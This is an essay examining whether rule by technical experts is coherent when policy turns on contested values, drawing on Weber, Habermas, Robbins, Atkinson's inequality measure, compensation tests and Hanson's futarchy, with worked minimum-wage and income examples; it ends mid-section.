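# Whether rule by technical experts is coherent when policy involves contested values

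## What technocracy means and where value judgements enter policy

Technocracy is government by people who hold power because of their technical knowledge, such as engineers, economists or epidemiologists. In its strong form, these experts would make every government decision. No actual state fits that description cleanly. In its weak form, an elected government makes most decisions itself and delegates certain tasks to experts, such as setting interest rates or approving medicines. Most people in rich countries live with a good deal of weak technocracy.

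People use the word "technocracy" loosely. Moore (2021), in *Architects and Engineers*, lists writers who apply it to bureaucrats, to elites in general and even to the conviction that policy needs an "evidence base". In most uses, he finds, it refers to the exercise of power "by means of, or justified by, special knowledge". The justification is the important part. A cabinet of clever graduates is a technocracy if its members justify their authority by their knowledge, but not if they owe their seats to an election.

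Technocracy, or rule by technical experts, differs from bureaucracy, which is rule through permanent offices. The French economist Vincent de Gournay coined the word "bureaucracy" in the eighteenth century from *bureau*, a desk. A bureaucrat's authority comes from the post and its rules, whether or not the person holding the post knows more than anyone else.

Taking expert advice is not technocracy either, because the politician still makes the decision. Alexiadou (2018), in *Technocratic Government and Economic Policy*, thinks it "at the very least confusing" to call politicians such as Hillary Clinton technocrats because they rely on technical advice. Political scientists counting technocrats often use a narrow test, which Alexiadou takes from McDonnell and Valbruzzi. At the time of appointment, a minister must never have held public office for a party, must belong to no party, and must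 have recognised expertise directly relevant to the job. This test suits cabinets but leaves out central bankers and the heads of regulatory agencies, who can have great influence over policy, so the wider sense is better for asking whether expert rule is coherent.

Epistocracy is broader still, because it distributes political power by knowledge, which can include knowledge of what is right as well as technical skill. Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* describes it as a regime in which those who know best rule. The philosopher Jason Brennan, its best-known living defender, describes something less like a ruling class. In *Return of the Philosopher King?*, a Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog post with an extract from a draft of his book *Against Democracy*, he calls a regime epistocratic to the extent that it formally distributes power by competence, skill and the good faith to act on that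 skill. Such a regime might give better-educated citizens extra votes, as John Stuart Mill proposed, weight every vote by the voter's score on a quiz about basic political facts, or let a qualified body veto laws passed by an ordinary parliament. None of these arrangements puts economists in charge of policy. Brennan told E-IR, a website on international relations, that he suspects an epistocracy would be less technocratic, because people who know about politics take government failure and civil rights seriously.

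### From philosopher-kings to finance ministers

The idea that knowledge entitles people to rule goes back at least to Plato. In Book 6 of *The Republic*, he compares a city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned navigation, and dismiss the true pilot, who stands for the philosopher, as a star-gazer. The American political theorist Michael Walzer replied in 1983 that a navigator's skill has no bearing on where the passengers want to go, a point Gilley (2016) repeats in *Technocracy and democracy as spheres of justice in public policy*. This reply works well against rule by engineers and economists but less well against Plato, whose philosophers are supposed to know the truth about goodness and justice and to frame the laws accordingly. They would therefore know both where the city should go and how to get there, which makes them epistocrats in the full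 sense.

Some two thousand years after Plato, the French aristocrat Saint-Simon gave scientists and artists the role Plato had given philosophers. In his *Letters from an Inhabitant of Geneva to His Contemporaries* (1803), he proposed that anyone could give money in memory of Isaac Newton and nominate three people in each of seven fields, from mathematics to music. The twenty-one winners would divide the money and gain great prestige, on condition that they took no post in government. Saint-Simon wanted power to follow "the degree of enlightenment", yet he feared that inventors in office would put their ideas into practice before anyone had corrected the mistakes. He also claimed that there is "only one interest common to all mankind", the progress of the sciences. If that were true, nobody would have to decide how much of one good to give up for another.

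Auguste Comte, a disciple of Henri de Saint-Simon, wrote in the 1820s that the government of things would replace the government of men. Later writers, including Friedrich Engels, turned this into "the administration of things", and most have credited it to Saint-Simon; *The Administration of Things*, a history of the phrase, traces it to Comte. Isaiah Berlin, lecturing at Oxford in 1958, explained that the slogan works only if people already agree on ends. Then only questions of means remain, and experts or machines can settle those much as engineers settle an argument.

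William H. Smyth, an American inventor, gave the word "technocracy" its modern sense in 1919. Planning boards had helped to run the American economy during the First World War, and some people concluded that engineers would manage industry better than businessmen did. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), the economist Thorstein Veblen proposed that a small council of technicians, with economists as consultants, allocate energy, materials and labour across the country. He thought this was unlikely to happen soon, because Americans trusted businessmen and regarded technicians as cranks. He described the council's duties as technological "in the main if not altogether", but they included securing an "equitable" supply of goods to consumers, and engineers aren't trained to decide what is equitable.

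The technocracy movement of the 1930s had the same gap. American newspapers covered it heavily for a few months in 1932 and early 1933, at the bottom of the Great Depression, before interest collapsed. The movement's leader, Howard Scott, wanted to abolish prices and measure all production in units of energy. Under the movement's plan, every adult would receive an equal allotment of energy certificates. Equal shares may be a good rule, but choosing it requires a value judgement that can't be derived from a survey of energy use.

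Technocrats now mostly take office by invitation. During the debt crisis of 2011, Greece and Italy both got governments led by unelected experts. Italy's was led by the economist Mario Monti, and in 2021 the country got another under Mario Draghi, a former central banker. Full technocratic governments remain rare, but individual technocratic ministers are not. *Exploring the Causes of Technocratic Minister Appointments in Europe* (Pilet, Puleo and Vittori, 2023) reports that such appointments had become more common over the previous decade than ever before. There are also permanent agencies that operate at arm's length from elected politicians, the best known of which is the independent central bank.

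Technocratic ministers bring their own political opinions to office. Alexiadou interviewed Aart Jan de Geus, who became Dutch employment minister in the early 2000s without belonging to a party or sitting in parliament. The prime minister wanted him to push through disability reforms that the older generation in the governing party disliked, and de Geus said that an outsider can do this because he starts "with a blank notebook". He owed nobody anything, which is a real advantage, but he still had political views. His policies were too market-friendly for the trade unions and milder than many ministers on the right would have liked. Alexiadou also reports a comparison of thirteen West European countries in which technocrat finance ministers were associated with cuts in social spending, even after allowing for financial crises. She leaves open how far the cuts reflect the ministers' own preferences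 and how far they reflect voters' situation in a crisis.

### Sorting the questions in a minimum wage rise

Positive claims describe what is or would be the case, while normative claims concern what is good or what someone ought to do. "Smoking causes cancer" is positive, and "the government should tax cigarettes" is normative. The Scottish philosopher David Hume remarked in 1740 that writers on morals slide from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step. The lesson usually drawn is that no set of purely factual premises entails a conclusion about what anyone ought to do, so a person who has only facts needs at least one normative premise before recommending a policy. This doesn't show that normative claims are mere taste, or that nobody can be better at judging them than anybody else.

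In an example with invented numbers, every economist in the country agrees that raising the minimum wage by one pound an hour will give a million low-paid workers about £1,800 more a year each, and that 20,000 others will lose their jobs. This forecast is a positive claim. Economists might get it wrong, and in practice they argue a great deal about such forecasts, but evidence bears on it. Other positive questions are how long the 20,000 will stay out of work, whether prices will rise, and who shops in the places where they rise.

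Whether to go ahead depends on whether raises for fifty people justify the loss of one person's job. More data on employment cannot settle this, because the example already assumes we have all the data. If the lost jobs paid £20,000 a year each, low-paid workers as a group lose £400 million in wages and gain £1.8 billion, so they come out well ahead. But anyone who judges the policy by these totals is assuming that a pound counts the same whether it is part of a small raise or part of someone's whole livelihood. That assumption may be right, but it is a value judgement.

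A value premise is easy to miss in real arguments. In *“Technocracy,” democracy ... and corruption and trust*, Ryan finds one in the economist Bryan Caplan's claim that an inefficient policy like the minimum wage is popular because voters haven't learned enough economics to see its drawbacks. Ryan points out that this follows only if efficiency must outweigh every other aim, which Caplan assumes without argument. A voter could know exactly how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate and still support it because she cares more about what the lowest-paid earn. Ryan accepts that experts may bring values into their analysis, but he wants them to do so openly and to defend those values as carefully as their figures.

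A priority question is about how much of one good thing to give up for another. The classic example is the trade-off between growth and welfare. Growth is an increase in a country's total output or income, whoever receives it. Welfare is how well people's lives go, and a judgement of a whole society's welfare also depends on how its members share the gains. The two often rise together, since richer countries can pay for more hospitals, but one can also rise without the other.

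Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, turned down a casino in 1970 because he thought it would corrupt the country's morals. In 2005 his son's government approved casinos to help the economy, although most of the public opposed them. Gilley estimates that they added roughly $1.5 billion to output in 2015. He compares this gain with the harm to about 27,000 problem gamblers, and assumes, in the critics' favour, that the casinos caused every case. Each addict would then have to cost society about $55,000 a year for the casinos to be a mistake, while the usual estimates run from $1,000 to $10,000. An analyst could easily approve the casinos on these figures. Gilley acknowledges that a critic might give social costs more weight than economic benefits. But even at $10,000 per addict, the harm comes to $270 million, so a critic would need to count each dollar of harm more than five times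 over to reject the casinos.

That margin is wide enough that people with quite different values could accept the result. But no research on gambling shows that five is too high, and the elder Lee never objected on financial grounds.

Economists have a way to compare policies that needs very little agreement about values. One policy Pareto-dominates another when it leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. If a new traffic system got every driver home sooner and left nobody worse off, hardly anyone would object to letting the engineers install it, though a strict egalitarian might if all the benefit went to the rich. Such policies are rare, because almost any law important enough for parliament to debate makes somebody worse off. Neither raising the minimum wage nor leaving it alone Pareto-dominates the other, since 20,000 people lose their jobs with the rise and a million miss out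 on a raise without it. The casinos fail the same test because they leave some gamblers worse off.

Economists rank policies in those cases with a social welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's income or well-being into one score, and favor the policy with the highest score. The simplest formula adds up all incomes, and a government that followed it would pursue growth and ignore who gets the money. Other formulas give more weight to gains for people who are worse off. How much more depends on a number called inequality aversion, which the person who builds the formula has to choose. Two economists with identical forecasts who choose different numbers can recommend opposite policies without either making a mistake in economics.

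Once a government has chosen a formula for scoring policies, working out which policy scores best is a difficult task for experts. Choosing the formula is a different task. An economist can know more than other people about how many jobs a wage rise will eliminate, but it is far from obvious that she, or anyone, knows more about how many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for the rise. It is therefore unclear whether "let those who know decide" can guide a government when the decision depends on priorities.

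## The argument that rule by experts is incoherent

Stating the doubt about "let those who know decide" step by step makes it easier to see what a defender of expert rule would have to deny.

1. Technocracy gives decisions to the people who know the answer.
2. Many policy decisions turn on priority questions.
3. Technical expertise yields no single answer to a priority question.
4. So on those decisions technocracy either gives no instruction, or it lets experts decide on some ground other than their expertise.

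The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of the first three steps. The word "technical" narrows step 3. There may be a correct number of lost jobs to accept in exchange for a higher minimum wage, and step 3 is only the claim that training in economics doesn't reveal it.

Few people call themselves technocrats, so most descriptions of what technocrats believe come from their critics. The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller, writing for the Aspen Institute in *Populism and Technocracy in Twenty-First-Century Europe*, applies the label to people who insist that there is only one correct policy even when the experts disagree. On that view, anyone who objects is irrational, and parliament has nothing to debate. Caramani (2017), in *Will vs. Reason*, describes technocracy as an ideal type, a deliberately pure version of something that exists only in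 mixed forms. His technocrats believe that a society has an objective common interest, and they use reason to find its goals as well as the means to reach them. Few finance ministers would accept that view, so Step 1 is fairest as a description of technocracy in its strong form.

An earlier form of the argument appeared in the dispute over economic planning. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) objected that central direction of an economy presupposes "a comprehensive common code of values", even though people who agree about methods still disagree about ends.

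Reiss (2019), in *Expertise, Agreement, and the Nature of Social Scientific Facts*, defends steps 2 and 3 against Jason Brennan, who compares good political judgement to the skill of pilots, plumbers and surgeons. A pilot and her passengers agree that they want to arrive safely and on time, and if the two goals conflict, safety comes first. Politics usually involves many goals, and they conflict constantly. An expert may understand the trade-off between wealth and security better than others, but Reiss holds that choosing between them depends on values "in no way more accessible to the expert than the layperson".

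Reiss contrasts politics and technical work a little too sharply. An operation for throat cancer may lengthen a man's life but leave him without his voice. He relies on the surgeon for the odds but decides for himself whether the extra years are worth it. If anything, this helps the argument, because even in a standard case of deferring to an expert, people decide for themselves what matters most. Reiss says less about why experts have no better access to values than anyone else, a claim that a defender of moral expertise would deny.

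### What the charge of incoherence amounts to

People who call technocracy incoherent could be making any of three complaints, some stronger than others: that it contradicts itself, that it fails to tell a government what to do, or that its justification doesn't cover what technocrats actually do.

Self-contradiction is the hardest form of incoherence to establish. The rule "let those who know decide" can be consistent even if nobody has the relevant knowledge, just as a will can consistently leave a house to the eldest grandchild of someone who has no grandchildren. If step 3 is true, a technocrat who believes that economists know the right trade-off between jobs and wages is wrong about what economists know, but he does not contradict himself. To do that, he would have to hold that experts should make every decision, that only technical knowledge entitles anyone to make one, and that technical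 knowledge leaves some decisions open. Most people who came to accept the third claim would drop one of the others.

A stronger objection is that technocracy doesn't specify what a government should do. A minister who resolves to do whatever economics shows to be right about the minimum wage will get only a forecast of jobs and earnings. But this objection describes a government that decides only what its knowledge can settle, and real governments rarely limit themselves to that.

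Experts in office claim authority because of their knowledge, but when values are contested they choose according to their conscience, their politics or the habits of their profession. I would call this mismatch between justification and practice more an overreach than a logical contradiction.

The argument does not show that experts choose badly. Somebody has to decide, and an economist may do so as well as anyone else. But a retired bus driver might too, and the reason for giving the economist the power was that she knew the answer. Viehoff sees a related difficulty. Citizens of a society with many different views may have reason to follow different experts, or none, in which case no single expert has authority over all of them.

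### Stiglitz and Robbins on the limits of economics

Joseph Stiglitz, a former chief economist of the World Bank, argues in the newspaper article *Don't Trust Technocrats* (2003) that a choice is purely technical only if nobody loses by it. Making a power station produce electricity more cheaply is mostly an engineering problem. Economic policy is usually different, because one policy may bring higher inflation and lower unemployment, or help investors at the expense of workers. When the International Monetary Fund bailed out East Asian countries in the 1990s, the bailouts helped foreign lenders while workers and local firms suffered. Other policies could have put more of the risk on the lenders. Stiglitz thinks the choice among these policies was political and that technocrats had no business making it, although they can still help a government avoid policies that leave everybody worse off.

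The test is too strict if taken literally. A more efficient power station may need fewer workers, and those who lose their jobs are worse off, so even Stiglitz's own example would fail. A health service that has already decided to prevent as many heart attacks as it can on a fixed budget can leave the choice of drug to its doctors, even though the maker of the rejected drug loses money. Whether a choice can be left to experts depends on whether somebody with the authority to do so has already decided how much the losses count.

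The article also treats two different complaints as one. Stiglitz criticises technocrats who urged Mexico to extend value added tax to food and medicines. He argues that in developing countries street vendors and small farmers do not pay the tax, so it encourages producers to stay in the untaxed part of the economy. If he is right, those technocrats made an economic mistake. The complaint about the East Asian bailouts would remain even if every forecast had been correct, and only that complaint supports step 3.

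Lionel Robbins, an economist at the London School of Economics, had drawn the boundary of economics much more sharply seventy years earlier. Most English economists at the time thought they had a scientific case for redistribution. They argued that the more money a man has, the less he values an extra pound, so a rich man must value it less than a poor man does. Moving a pound from the rich man to the poor man would therefore raise total satisfaction, provided that production didn't suffer. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) accepted that one person values an extra pound less as he gets richer, but denied that this shows a rich man values it less than a poor man does.

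If we disagree about whether a man prefers bread to beer at certain prices, we can ask him or watch what he buys. If we disagree about whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than his neighbour gets from £2,000, asking them won't help, because each may claim to get more and we have no way to check. Robbins imagined a visitor who insisted that members of his own caste got ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower caste. We might be furious with him, but we couldn't prove him wrong. Robbins concluded that comparing one person's satisfaction with another's is "essentially normative" and lies outside economic science.

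Robbins applied this to the minimum wage. He was certain that holding wages above the market level caused unemployment, and he allowed that an economist might privately think the policy's supporters lacked imagination. But if a society considers the gain worth the lost jobs, it has made no error in economics, since "Economics is neutral as between ends". He pictured a committee made up of Jeremy Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. Its members would never agree on whether charging interest is moral, but they might well agree on what happens when the state regulates interest rates, with Lenin perhaps dissenting.

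Robbins set a very high standard of proof for comparing how much different people benefit from something. Nobody seriously doubts that a starving child gets more out of a sandwich than a banker who has just had lunch, even though it can't be proved. Robbins knew that people make such comparisons every day, and he attributed them to convention. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, reports that most economists came to share his view, but argues that they should make these comparisons.

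Step 3 doesn't depend on who wins that dispute. Even if a meter could measure satisfaction exactly, economists would still have to decide whether to aim for the highest total or to put the people with the lowest readings first. Robbins similarly argued that even if a policy were certain to increase total satisfaction, it wouldn't follow that a government ought to adopt it.

### Two policies and one number

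The British economist Anthony Atkinson found a way to write this kind of decision down as a single number. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, scored a distribution of income by its "equally distributed equivalent", the income that would be exactly as good as the actual distribution if everybody received it. "As good" here means good in the eyes of a particular judge. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) counts it as the great merit of Atkinson's method that the judge's values are out in the open, in the number for inequality aversion. If ε stands for that number and x₁ to xₙ are the incomes of n people, the score is

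$$\left(\frac{x_1^{1-\varepsilon}+\dots+x_n^{1-\varepsilon}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}$$

When ε is 0, the score is the ordinary average. When ε is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of the product of their incomes. As ε rises further, the score moves towards the lowest income.

Suppose a government must choose between two policies for a country of two people. Policy G, for growth, gives them incomes of 20 and 100. Policy W, for welfare, gives them 30 and 80. Total income is higher under G, at 120 against 110, but the poorer person earns more under W.

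| Inequality aversion | Score of G | Score of W | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 55.0 | G |
| 0.5 | 52.4 | 52.0 | G |
| 1 | 44.7 | 49.0 | W |
| 2 | 33.3 | 43.6 | W |

Going from G to W takes 20 from the richer person and gives only 10 to the poorer one, so W is better only if a unit of income counts, on average, more than twice as much when it goes to the poorer person. The ranking flips near 0.54, where it counts almost exactly twice as much.

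So an economist who sets inequality aversion at 0.4 will recommend G, and a colleague who sets it at 0.7 will recommend W. Neither value is extreme. At 0.4, an extra unit for someone with an income of 20 counts about 1.9 times as much as one for someone with 100, and at 0.7 it counts about 3.1 times as much. Atkinson found the same effect with real incomes, where the ranking of countries by inequality depended heavily on the value he chose.

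Economists try to estimate inequality aversion, for instance from the distribution of incomes in different countries. Such an estimate may show how much weight a society's policies appear to put on equality. To recommend a policy on that basis, an economist must also assume that the government ought to keep to that weight. That assumption may be a good one in a democracy, but it makes the public the authority on priorities and leaves the economist to report what the public wants.

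Agreement among economists wouldn't settle the matter either. If every economist chose 1, a government would get a single answer, but that answer might reflect the kind of people who study economics rather than anything they learned. Surveys can help show how much economists disagree about values, but a survey alone can't settle step 3, which concerns whether their training gives them a reason to prefer one number to another. Even someone who is sure that equality matters has to choose among many ways to measure it, of which Atkinson's formula is only one, and Reiss asks who decides which index is appropriate.

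### Could the winners pay the losers?

Robbins's conclusion left economists with very little to recommend, since even free trade, which most of them had supported for a century, makes somebody worse off. *Welfare economics*, a post on the blog Interfluidity, quotes the British economist John Hicks's complaint that so much caution was "very conducive to the euthanasia of our science".

In 1939 Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor each proposed a solution. As Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, a reform passes their test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay. Kaldor's example was Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which hurt landowners and made bread cheaper for everyone else. He thought that whether to compensate the landowners was a political question on which an economist, as an economist, could hardly have an opinion.

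G passes this test. In a move from W to G, the richer person gains 20 and the poorer one loses 10. The richer person could hand over 10 and still be 10 better off than in W. The poorer person would then have 30 and the richer one 90, which Pareto-dominates W. In a move from G to W, the poorer person gains only 10, which is not enough to compensate the richer person for losing 20. So an economist can apparently recommend G without comparing one person's satisfaction with another's.

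But if nobody pays, the poorer person has 20, and it doesn't help him that he could have had 30. With only one good to share out, the test just compares totals, 120 against 110. This counts every unit of income equally, whoever receives it, which is the same as setting inequality aversion to 0. The value judgement is still there, but it is harder to see because the economist no longer has to write down a number.

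If the richer person does pay, the objection no longer applies, but the government has then adopted a third policy, G with compensation. Reiss notes that governments seldom compensate the losers from trade deals in full, and that money can't replace everything they lose. A winemaker whose vineyard closes, for example, loses his occupation even if he is compensated.

Defenders of the test sometimes say that a government makes thousands of decisions and people who lose from one will gain from another, so nearly everyone ends up better off if the total keeps growing. This prediction about gains and losses over many years could be true, but it fails if the same people keep losing. A government that relied on it would also have to decide how long the losers should wait.

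The test also has a logical problem. In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change and its reversal can both pass. Suppose Adam has two loaves and Eve has one cheese, and a reform would leave Adam with one loaf and Eve with two cheeses. Both prefer one loaf and one cheese to two of either. After the reform, Eve could give Adam a cheese. He would then have one of each, which he prefers to his original two loaves, and she would have the one cheese she started with, so the reform passes. But if the government reversed it, Adam could give Eve a loaf. He would have one loaf, as he did after the reform, and she would have one of each, which she prefers to two cheeses, so the reversal passes too.

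Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and its reversal doesn't. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* describes how lawyers and philosophers have used his result to question benefit-cost analysis in general. Reversals are probably the lesser problem in practice. Feldman points out that they can't happen when there is only one good, as in the choice between G and W. Economists who assess particular projects usually assume that relative prices stay the same, which has much the same effect. Scitovsky's stricter rule also does nothing for the poorer person under G, because G passes it and he still has 20.

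### Where a defender of technocracy can reply

One reply denies step 2 for some decisions. Government as a whole has to settle priorities, but a particular agency may not have to. If parliament has already chosen the goal, the experts only have to find the best means. In *We can't trust experts, but we can't live without them*, Grundmann accepts a "legitimate technocracy" of specialists who apply established rules to familiar problems, as they do in engineering and much of public administration. He thinks specialists are of little help once values conflict. This reply defends technocracy only in its weak form. It also requires a goal precise enough that the agency doesn't have to choose between values while carrying it out. The goal "raise incomes and reduce inequality" would not be precise enough to decide between G and W.

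A bolder defender would dispute step 3 and say that some priorities are correct and that some people are better than others at recognising them. A wise person might then know the right number for inequality aversion. This would justify government by people with moral expertise, a form of epistocracy, but it would justify government by economists only if economists had that expertise. And if some values can't be compared at all, there would be no right number for even a wise person to know.

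Step 1 can also be challenged. It assumes that experts must know the answer to have a claim to decide, but perhaps they only need to know more than everyone else. Appeal court judges often disagree, yet the court still reaches a decision because they vote. A panel of economists could likewise vote on a value for inequality aversion for the government to use. But the government would still need a reason to count only the economists' votes.

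## The reply that elected governments choose goals and experts choose means

Suppose parliament decides that losing one job is acceptable if at least thirty low-paid workers get a raise. The minimum wage rise in the invented example gives fifty raises for each lost job, so it goes ahead. One of the economists behind the forecast may privately think that ten raises would have been enough, and another may think that anything under a hundred is too few. They can still sign the same report, because they weren't asked to judge what ratio is acceptable.

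This reply grants that technical training can't settle which priorities are right, but holds that experts who work for an elected government don't need it to. Disagreement among experts about priorities does no more harm than disagreement among bus drivers about where the buses should go. It is also clear whom to blame when things go wrong. Voters can remove the politicians if the ratio they chose turns out to be callous, and ministers can replace the forecasters if 100,000 jobs disappear instead of the predicted 20,000. If people disagree about economic policy mostly because they predict different results, as Milton Friedman argued in 1953, good forecasts would end most of the argument.

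Modern states rely heavily on this division. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (Hicks 2023) describes how the United States reconciled expert agencies with democracy by putting the experts under political appointees. The appointees get their authority from the voters, and the experts get theirs from their competence. The two don't conflict as long as controversial values play no part in the experts' work, a condition philosophers call the value-free ideal. In the 1970s and 1980s, American regulators built this ideal into their procedures. Scientists were to estimate how likely and how serious a hazard was ("risk assessment"), and politicians were to decide what to do about it ("risk management").

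### Weber's official and Weber's leader

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic statement of this division between goals and means in *Science as a Vocation*, a 1917 lecture to students in Munich. He said that science can show which means will achieve an end, what else those means will bring about, and whether a person's aims are consistent with one another, but not that the end is worth having. Weber thought that ultimate values conflict and that each person must choose between them.

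Weber also distinguished the duties of officials from those of political leaders. An official who thinks an order is mistaken should object, but if his superior insists, he should carry it out as conscientiously as if he agreed with it. A political leader may not do this, because he has to answer personally for what he decides.

Weber wanted a leader at the top because officials can't supply the goals. As Berkovski explains in *Bureaucrats rule the world, not leaders*, Weber held that a bureaucracy is extremely good at raising revenue or supplying a war once told to, but no help in deciding whether the war is worth fighting. If nobody outside controls the officials, they govern by their own values. Weber thought this had happened in Germany during the First World War and hoped that a popularly elected leader with enough personal authority would prevent it.

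Berkovski doubts that such a leader could do so. Candidates win elections by voicing preferences that voters already have, and once in office they know only what their officials tell them. In January 1917 the German Admiralty demanded unrestricted submarine warfare to cut off Britain's trade. The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, used trade figures and diplomatic reports to argue, correctly, that Britain would adapt and America would join the war. But the High Command sided with the navy, and the Kaiser gave way to what looked like superior expertise.

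Everyone in the dispute wanted Germany to win, but having a clear goal did not help the Kaiser decide which experts to believe. An elected leader could have faced the same difficulty. If politicians only supply goals, someone else has to judge between rival forecasts.

### Habermas's three models

In a 1963 essay, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished three ways in which science and politics can work together. Sager (2007) summarises them in *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance*. In the decisionistic model, politicians who know little science give orders to a professional administration, much as Weber wanted. In the technocratic model, a specialised, scientifically informed administration dominates the politicians. In the pragmatistic model, the two work together on a problem and neither is in charge.

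Habermas rejected the first two models, decisionism and technocracy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he objected that decisionism treats people's values as brute facts that no argument can change, so leaders can only pick some values over others or add them all up. Technocracy treats goals such as economic growth and national security as "objective necessities", and people stop asking what kind of growth they want and why. Discussion among citizens makes no difference under either model.

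In the pragmatistic model, politicians tell scientists which problems need solving, scientists tell politicians what is possible and with what trade-offs, and both may change their minds. Habermas took this idea from the American philosopher John Dewey and wanted the public to take part in the discussion. His view is closer to Weber's than the labels suggest, because Weber also thought that people should learn what trade-offs their aims involve. But Weber thought that nobody could show the final choice to be right, while Habermas thought that public argument could give people better reasons for one choice than for another.

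Sager used Habermas's models to compare how Swiss cantons try to prevent alcohol abuse. He surveyed the cantons in writing and judged them on the breadth and suitability of their policies and on the services they delivered. Overall, cantons where administrators dominated and had close ties to scientists did best. That arrangement is closer to technocracy than to the model Habermas preferred. But the comparison rated the cantons' prevention programmes without considering whether citizens would rather have spent the money on something else.

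### Futarchy, the purest version

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has proposed the most thorough separation of goals from means. Democracy combines the public's values with its information, he said on the podcast Clearer Thinking, and it does a poor job with the information, which is the only part he wants to change. Hanson (2007), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, calls his alternative futarchy. It would work like this:

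1. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and set up agencies to calculate it every year.
2. Somebody pays a fee to propose a new policy.
3. Traders bet on how high the measure will be if the policy becomes law. In a separate market, they bet on how high it will be if the policy does not.
4. If the first market's price is clearly higher than the second's, the proposal becomes law.
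5. The agencies later publish the measure, and traders collect on the bets that still stand.

Suppose the measure runs from 0 to 1 and the proposal is to raise the minimum wage. A trader pays 62 cents for an asset that will pay as many dollars as the measure reads, so she gets 65 cents if it reads 0.65. If the rise doesn't become law, the market calls off the trade and she gets her money back. She therefore has to think only about what will happen if the rise goes through, and the price in this market is the traders' joint estimate of welfare with the rise. If the price in the other market is 60 cents, they expect the rise to increase welfare by 0.02. In symbols, a government adopts the new policy N in place of the status quo Q when

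$$E[W \mid N] > E[W \mid Q]$$

where *W* is the measure and *E*[*W* | *N*] is its expected value if N becomes law. To stop small fluctuations from making laws, Hanson suggests that the gap might have to be at least twice the spread between buying and selling prices, in each of two consecutive weeks.

Under this arrangement, the Kaiser would not have had to choose between the chancellor and the navy. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can make money by correcting it, and people who are often wrong lose money and influence. Hanson cites a comparison in which betting markets beat the major polls 451 times out of 596 at predicting American presidential elections. At Hewlett-Packard, markets beat the official forecasts of printer sales in six cases out of eight. Those are short-term bets on things that are easy to count, and a nation's welfare over several decades is much harder to predict.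 Hanson replies in his blog post *Response to Suri Re Futarchy* that anyone who judges policies by their long-term results has to forecast those results somehow.

Hanson opposes putting recognised experts in office. In *Futarchy*, a short statement of the idea, he warns that they might serve their own interests and would soon stop being the people who know most. Futarchy would still base policy on knowledge, but that knowledge could come from anyone who has it.

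### What the measure of welfare has to contain

All the priority questions are now part of defining *W*. Hanson's simplest suggestion is to take the square root of GDP in each period and average it over the future, discounting later years by a few per cent a year. A slightly more complicated suggestion is to divide the population into groups, take the square root of each group's income and add up the results. Later versions could include lifespan, leisure, the environment, "cultural prowess" and happiness.

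The choice between these formulas can decide policy before anyone places a bet. Policy G gives two people incomes of 20 and 100, while policy W gives them 30 and 80. G wins if the measure is total income. G also wins if the measure is the sum of the square roots of the two incomes, but only by 14.47 to 14.42. If the representatives give the poorer person's square root 6 per cent more weight than the richer person's, W wins.

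A measure that combines several goods needs an exchange rate between every pair of them. Suppose a legislature's measure adds average annual income in thousands of pounds to five times life expectancy in years. The legislature has then decided that an extra year of life expectancy is worth £5,000 of average annual income. The rate can vary, since a year of life may be worth more money in a rich country than in a poor one, but the formula has to give a rate for every situation that might arise.

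The representatives also have to decide who counts. Hanson thinks population changes may be among the hardest things to deal with. He suggests a country might weight any person anywhere at 10 per cent, and its allies, possible children, and likely immigrants and emigrants at 50 per cent. These weights would affect almost every decision about immigration, and no betting market could determine them.

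Hanson doesn't think needing all this is a fault peculiar to futarchy. He points out that standard decision theory requires anyone who acts consistently to behave as if all their values were on one scale. That is right if the person can rank every pair of outcomes, which the theory assumes. But governments get by without being consistent. They may spend far more to prevent a death on the railways than on the roads, and few voters notice. Writing down a single rate would expose such anomalies, which is a point in futarchy's favour, but it would also force a legislature to agree on something it has so far avoided discussing.

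### When the goal is too vague to follow

Legislatures seldom state their goals precisely enough to settle trade-offs, often for good political reasons. For example, members who could not agree on how much a cleaner river is worth can still all vote for clean rivers.

The United States Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set limits on common pollutants that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". In 2001 the Supreme Court confirmed that the agency may not consider costs when it sets them. Scientists had found no level of ozone below which they could be sure that nobody would be harmed, and a limit of zero would have closed down much of the economy. So when the agency set a limit of 0.08 parts per million instead of 0.07, it had to decide which remaining risks were acceptable, because Congress had not.

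A defender of the division can answer that this is a reason to write better laws. Hanson describes how a legislature might do so gradually, starting with GDP as its measure and then considering amendments. Supporters of an amendment would point to real or imaginary choices that the new measure gets right and the old one gets wrong, opponents would do the reverse, and the representatives would decide which errors they could best tolerate. No one would have to think of all the exchange rates at once. If a law turned out to be vague, an agency could also send the question back to the legislature instead of answering it quietly.

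This division works for narrow tasks, and a central bank's mandate may be precise enough, but it is harder to apply to the whole of government because some of what people value is hard to measure without judging it. Hanson suggests that several independent commissions could rank city centres for beauty and comfort, with the median ranking going into the measure of welfare. But the commissioners would make value judgements, so the legislature would have delegated part of the choice of goals.

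### Learning what one wants from what it costs

A couple ask an architect for a house with four bedrooms and a large garden. The drawings show them that the fourth bedroom would take up half the garden, and they decide that they only ever needed three bedrooms. They couldn't have given the architect a final list of their priorities before she started work, even though she hasn't told them what to want.

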